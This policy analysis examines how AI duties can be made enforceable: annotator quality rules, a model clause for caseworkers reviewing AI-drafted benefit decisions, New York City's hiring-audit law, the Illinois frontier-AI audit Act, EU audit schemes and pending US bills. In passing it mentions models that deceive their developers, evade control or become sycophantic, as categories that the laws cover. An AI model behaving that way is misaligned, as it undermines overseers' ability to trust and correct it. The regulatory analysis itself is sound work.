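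A regulator can enforce these rules by asking for the file. It can also test the accuracy figure, and a provider that promised 95 percent and delivered 80 would have to explain the gap. But the provider could thoroughly document poor annotation, or include no heading for annotators, as in Anthropic's public summary. The Commission has asked for a harmonised standard on dataset quality, which would be a natural place to require details about annotators.

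China also regulates how the work is done. Its rules on generative AI require developers to write clear annotation rules and train annotators. A regulator could prove a breach by showing that the annotation rules are vague or missing, or by using the training records. These duties are sensible, and Laux and Ruschemeier cite research in which clearer rules and higher pay improved annotators' performance. But clear rules can be wrong. If the instructions mistakenly count severance pay as wages, well-trained annotators will apply that mistake consistently.

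A duty that protects claimants would therefore also cover accuracy. It could require the provider to test annotators on hidden items written by outside benefits lawyers. The provider would also have to record each annotator's score on each rule that can decide a claim, and the version of the instructions in force. If an annotator kept getting one rule wrong, the provider would have to discard or redo the affected ratings before releasing the model, and the regulator could use the records to check that this was done.

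Neither the EU duties nor China's duty to train annotators requires a developer to use human feedback, so a provider that finds the rules for annotators too expensive can switch to cheaper AI ratings. Requiring human ratings would prevent that, but it would be a poor rule because human ratings can make a model more sycophantic or more misleading. It makes more sense to apply the duty to the judgements that shape the model, whether a person or an AI makes them. An AI rater would then have to pass the same test items as a person, and the records would have to name whoever wrote its principles.

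### A model clause for the caseworker

The clause below is for an office whose model drafts benefit decisions. It binds the office so that a caseworker without enough time or training doesn't take the blame.

1. **Role.** No decision takes effect until a named reviewer has accepted, changed or rejected the draft.
2. **Competence.** Before starting, and every year afterwards, the reviewer must pass a test on benefits law and on the model's known faults. Someone outside the office sets the test.
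3. **Time.** The office may not assign a reviewer more than six drafts an hour or set a target for the number approved.
4. **Information.** The reviewer must have the whole file. The screen must show which payments, dates and legal rules the draft relies on.
5. **Authority.** The reviewer may change or reject any draft. Nobody may reinstate a rejected draft unless a second qualified person decides the claim again and writes down why.
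6. **Record.** The office keeps the draft, the decision, the reviewer's name, the time spent, and the reasons for every change and for a random sample of approvals. It keeps them until the time for an appeal has passed, and for at least two years.
7. **Test.** Each year an independent examiner decides again, without seeing the drafts or the decisions, 600 randomly chosen claims in which the reviewer accepted the draft and 300 in which the reviewer changed it. The office also tests its reviewers on 250 invented claims, each with one known error. It publishes the results. If review has not left fewer errors than the drafts contained, the office must stop using the model for the claims concerned until it has corrected the problem.

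An inspector could check the first six items from the records, a few interviews and a few rejected test drafts. The seventh is included because an office could satisfy the other six without catching any problems.

The examiner needs the changed drafts to find out whether review helps at all, because a reviewer who accepts a draft leaves it as right or wrong as it was. The caseworker in the earlier example corrects 30 drafts a month and spoils 38, so only 44 percent of her changes are improvements. With 300 changed drafts, the margin of error is about 5.6 percentage points, just small enough to conclude that she does more harm than good. The regulator could give wrongful denials more weight, as long as it fixes the weights before anyone sees the results. The examiner uses the 600 accepted drafts to estimate how many errors she misses. If about 2 percent of them are wrong, the margin is roughly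 one percentage point. The invented claims cover rare faults that may not appear in either sample.

Item 3 is the easiest to criticise, because some claims take two minutes and others an hour, and a reviewer can spend ten minutes on a draft without thinking about it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn more generally that measures fixed in advance for every use will miss important parts of the context. The limit should therefore be an average over the day, and the regulator should set it for each type of decision after a pilot and revise it as test results come in. But the limit should still be a number, because an office with a backlog will interpret "sufficient time" as whatever time it has.

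### What the clause would cost

Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a month, has two part-time reviewers, and would need 40 minutes to decide a claim without the model. Each reviewer gets 24 hours of training and testing a year. Reviewers write down their reasons for 100 decisions a month, which takes two minutes per decision. For each invented claim, two experts each spend 40 minutes agreeing on the right answer, and one spends another 20 minutes writing the faulty draft.

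| Task | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Reviewing 1,000 drafts at ten minutes each | 167 |
| Training and competence tests | 4 |
| Writing down reasons | 3 |
| Deciding 75 claims again | 50 |
| Preparing the invented claims | 35 |
| Reviewing the invented claims | 3 |
| Total | 262 |

Deciding every claim by hand would take 667 hours, so the office would still save about 400 hours a month, or more than two full-time jobs. The clause takes 95 hours a month on top of the review itself. Thirty offices that use the same model could share the invented claims, which would reduce each office's total to about 229 hours. These figures leave out the cost of changing the software, which the provider would probably pass on in its price.

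The saving shrinks quickly when claims are simple. On the same assumptions, the office breaks even if an unaided decision takes about twelve and a half minutes. If it takes less, the office would do better to let caseworkers decide unaided, or to ask whether a well-tested program could apply the rule without a reviewer, as Green suggests for decisions that need little discretion.

A small office can't meet item 7 alone. With 50 claims a month, it would have 600 claims a year and perhaps 40 changed drafts. The regulator would have to pool the results of similar offices and order an individual office to stop only when its own records, such as reinstated drafts or approvals after 30 seconds, suggest a problem.

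## Writing enforceable duties to audit and disclose

The independent examiner in the model clause audits one kind of decision in one office, and benefits law usually supplies the right answer. A law that requires audits of whole companies has to settle much more. It must specify who is covered, what the auditor examines and against which standard, who may do the work, what they can see and how they are paid. It must also specify what they report and to whom, what the company may redact, and the penalty for a breach. New York City's experience shows how much can go wrong with coverage and penalties alone.

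### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men, or 25 and 40 percent:

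$$\frac{0.25}{0.40} = 0.625$$

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under another law. The ratio is also 0.625 if the tool selects 2 of 8 women and 4 of 10 men, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Still, this audit duty is unusually clear, because anyone with the four numbers can check the result.

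Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for audits from 391 employers and found only 18, along with 13 of the required notices. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. So an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer broke the law, was exempt or used no such tool.

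The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. That is not surprising, since candidates can't complain about being scored by software if they never learn of it. Those who wanted to complain might also have failed, because the city's 311 hotline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject.

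### The Illinois audit clause

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York had an equivalent requirement. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The table breaks down the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315).

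| Part of the clause | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included | Developers that spend heavily but earn little |
| What is audited | Compliance with Section 10, on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements | Incident reporting, which is in Section 15 |
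| Standard | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Which standards those are for AI |
| Auditor | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | What counts as a financial interest |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Interviews and use of the model |
| Payment | The developer pays, but not according to the results | Whether the auditor is hired again |
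| Report | Whether the developer "substantially complied", material deviations, internal controls, methods, staff and conflicts of interest, signed by the lead auditor | What the auditor asked for and didn't get |
| Recipients | The public and the state, within 30 days after the developer receives the report | When the auditor must finish |
| Redactions | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law, with reasons | Who checks the reasons |
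| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Any penalty for the auditor |

It is clearer who the Act covers than who New York City's law covers, because the Act's coverage depends on computing power and revenue, not on how much weight someone gives a score. From 2027 large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have. Anyone can then compare the list with the audits posted online. A developer that claims to have stayed just below the computing threshold would be missing from both, and the Act doesn't require it to prove the claim.

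The Act also focuses narrowly on "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An auditor could therefore complete every step the Act requires without noticing that a model misclassifies severance pay as wages.

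Even within that purpose, the Act limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own plan for handling incidents, but needn't check whether it reported incidents to the state on time. Oddly, Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own Act only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

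### A standard that the developer writes

Section 10 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, such as setting risk thresholds, applying safeguards and securing model weights. It doesn't set minimum thresholds or safeguards. Two developers could write:

- "Before release, we test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and we don't release it if it scores above 20 percent on this test."
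- "We take biological risks seriously and carry out appropriate testing before release."

An auditor can check the first promise by looking up two dates and a score, but almost any testing would satisfy the second. A developer also violates the Act if it doesn't follow its own framework, so making the more precise promise carries more legal risk. A developer may weaken its framework during the year if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Its auditor should therefore check its conduct on each date against the version in force at the time.

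There is a reasonable case for letting developers write these frameworks, because they know their models best and a test written into a statute could be out of date before the first audit. But an agency can set minimum requirements and update them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set them within 180 days and review them every year.

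The bill would also require more than compliance from the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, with reports at least every six months. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply. If the verifier only compared expected values, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $10 billion. The benefit estimate would also probably come mainly from the developer.

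### "Substantially complied"

Suppose a developer keeps 49 of the 50 commitments in its framework but breaks the one to test a new model before using it widely inside the company. It has kept 98 percent of its commitments, but the one it broke may matter more than the other 49 combined.

The auditor must also describe "material deviations", so a conscientious auditor would report the missing test. But the Illinois General Assembly defined neither "substantially" nor "material", which leaves the auditor to decide whether to report the failure. The auditor could instead list every commitment with a separate finding, and the state could then decide which failures were serious.

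"Generally accepted auditing standards" has an established meaning in finance, where auditors have long-standing rules on sampling, evidence and opinions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested turning to established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Schruers represents firms that would face the audits, but he is right that these definitions are missing. Without them, one auditor could spend three weeks reading policies and another a year inspecting systems, and both could claim to have followed best practice. A state could narrow this range by naming a minimum assurance level, such as one of those Brundage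 and colleagues propose.

### What the auditor may see

The word "materials" in the Illinois access rule clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers talking to a safety researcher or running tests on the model. The U.S. House of Representatives bill copies much of the Illinois clause but adds "records, personnel, systems". It also requires "timely" access, whereas under the Illinois wording a developer could delay access without refusing it.

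The auditor and the developer may also disagree about what is "reasonably necessary". If the auditor asks for six months of internal messages about a safety test and the developer offers only the final test report, the Act appoints no one to settle the dispute before the audit ends. The developer can also forbid the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and the Act doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable. For the largest developers, the federal bill would require such limits to be "narrowly tailored" and would require the verifier to describe any material limitation in the report. The Illinois report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to describe what the developer withheld.

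Employees may hesitate to fill the gaps by talking to the outside auditor. The Illinois Act protects staff who work on these risks if they report a danger or violation to the state, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to the outside auditor. Other whistleblower law might protect an employee who confided in an auditor, but few people would want to rely on that after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

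### Choosing and paying the auditor

Illinois bars a developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, but doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Developers therefore keep the power that Gujarat's plants had over their auditors before the reform. If an audit is worth $1 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five more years, a harsh report could cost the auditor $5 million, even though the contract doesn't tie the fee to the result.

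The bar on financial interests has a similar gap. It plainly rules out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it may not rule out a consulting firm that earns $50 million a year from selling the developer's products. A developer could argue that this is an ordinary business relationship, not a financial interest in the company. At the panel Keith covered, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said lawmakers in his state are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

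### Who reads the full report

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency. If they ask to see the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the Illinois General Assembly apparently expected the state to obtain some, although it didn't require developers to hand them over.

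The developer must give a reason for each redaction, but if it blacks out a page as a trade secret, an official who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether the page described a model's design or a failed safety test. The federal bill would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Verifiers of the largest developers would also send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the findings first.

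The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, so it could sign a contract in December 2028, receive the report well into 2029, and still say it had met the duty for 2028.

### Penalties and incident reports

A maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest developer the Act covers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs roughly the same amount, so a developer that skipped its first audit might lose very little money. The Attorney General could try to count the failure to audit and the failure to publish as separate violations. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer 90 days late could owe up to $90 million.

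The Illinois penalties apply only to developers. An auditor who signed a false report might face a fraud claim under other law, but not a fine under this Act. An earlier draft of the federal bill went further and made licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. Immunity might persuade small non-profits to take on audits when a single disaster could otherwise bankrupt them. But it would also remove one of the stronger reasons to be careful, so a cap on liability for honest mistakes would be a better compromise.

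Duties to report incidents look much easier to enforce than audits because they have deadlines. According to Levi and colleagues, the deadline is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. But it applies only if the event counts as an incident. In Illinois, loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. As far as anyone has reported, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. It would probably have to qualify under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute that it does. The federal bill lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury, so it would be much harder to argue under that bill that the breach didn't count.

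### Audits and evaluations in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act itself contains most of the standard for these audits. Auditors check whether a platform has complied with its duties under the Act, such as assessing risks to users, and with any codes of conduct it has signed. They give a conclusion on each duty, and under the Commission's audit rules one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform complied with every other duty.

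The platform still selects and pays the auditor, but the rules on independence are more specific than in Illinois. The auditor must not provide non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Regulators receive the full report even if the public version is redacted. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

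The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer in subject matter to the Illinois Act but less strict. Signing is voluntary, though it is a convenient way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is shown to be about as safe as one already assessed or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A public call open for 20 working days can count as such a search. With so few evaluators available, a company that offered poor terms might well get no suitable reply, so the regulator should ask to see the offer.

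The Code also requires companies to organise checks internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning them helps an outside evaluator find the right person to question, but an employee who provides assurance still depends on the company for a salary.

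| Scheme | Standard | Who gets the full findings | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Section 10 and the developer's own framework | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Duties in the law, and codes the platform has signed | The platform and its regulators | 6 percent of worldwide turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code's commitments on systemic risk | The provider and the Commission | None for leaving the Code; up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million for breaching the AI Act |
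| FRONTIER bill, as introduced | The developer's framework; adequacy as well for the largest | The developer and the Under Secretary | $1 million per violation per day |

### California's bills and the White House accord

The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed who checks AI systems. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. A register would give the agency somewhere to record complaints, which Illinois lacks, but it wouldn't make auditors independent.

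President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it consists mainly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord could encourage companies to build relationships with auditors before any law requires it, but a company that later dismissed its auditor would break no legal duty under the accord. If a company advertised audits that never took place, a regulator could perhaps argue that it had deceived consumers, but would have to prove the deception instead of just showing that a required report is missing.

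### Federal bills since October

Congress had not passed an audit duty by early December 2026. The FRONTIER bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its future form was uncertain. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers over catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois Act among the state laws this provision targets.

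Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the version she summarized in November would keep state laws that offer stronger protection and override weaker ones, though she hadn't yet published the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

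Anthropic has proposed its own bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent serious risk to the government within 72 hours, without waiting for an annual report. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which would benefit Anthropic if the federal duties were weaker than those of Illinois.

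MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models for review before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and allow the release of a dangerous model. A review before release also can't establish whether the developer kept its promises over the following year, so it would complement an annual audit rather than replace it.

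None of the three speakers on Keith's panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so state legislators still have good reason to get the wording right.

### The wording that matters most

Legislators could fix several of the Illinois Act's weaknesses without changing who chooses the auditor or sets the standard. The suggested wording below replaces a judgement with an event an official can look up.

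| Current approach | Wording that is easier to enforce | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A developer outside the thresholds files nothing | A company that trains a model with more than a tenth of the threshold files its computing total, signed by an executive | No statement, or records that contradict it |
| "Annually retain" an auditor | The auditor delivers a report on each calendar year by 31 March | No report on 1 April |
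| "Substantially complied" | The report lists every commitment in force that year, with a finding on each | A commitment missing from the list |
| Materials "reasonably necessary" | The developer grants each request for records, systems or interviews within five working days, or sends written reasons to the auditor and the state | A request with no answer on the sixth day |
| The state receives a redacted copy | The auditor sends the full report to the state and the developer on the same day | Two different dates, or two different versions |
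| One capped fine per violation | Each day counts as a separate violation, including each day of refused access | The dates of the request and the reply |

The first row could also be adapted for New York City. An employer that uses a scoring tool but considers itself exempt could file a one-page statement of how much weight it gives the score. The city could then check a random sample of these statements instead of waiting for complaints from candidates who don't know about the tools.

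Two other choices matter more and will meet more resistance. The first is who sets the standard. An agency should set minimum requirements, such as which dangers developers must test for before release and before wide internal use, and should let developers choose better tests as the technology changes. An emergency-management agency may not have the staff to write them, so Illinois could start by adopting requirements that the federal government or a standards body has already written.

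The second is who chooses the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers a shared fee to pay for administering the Act. It could fund audits the same way and assign the auditors itself, with back-checks like those in Gujarat. If there are too few evaluators for a random draw, the developer could veto one name for a stated conflict of interest and the state could choose from the rest.

If legislators could make only one of these two changes, Illinois would probably gain more from the minimum standard. Gujarat's auditors had legal pollution limits to measure against, while in Illinois even the most independent auditor would often have no comparable standard. New York City, by contrast, requires a precise calculation but has little idea which employers should be making it.

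Illinois has some time to amend the Act before the first audits, but any amendment meant to shape them would have to pass in 2027. The state agency's first report, which must recommend updates to the Act, isn't due until 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.
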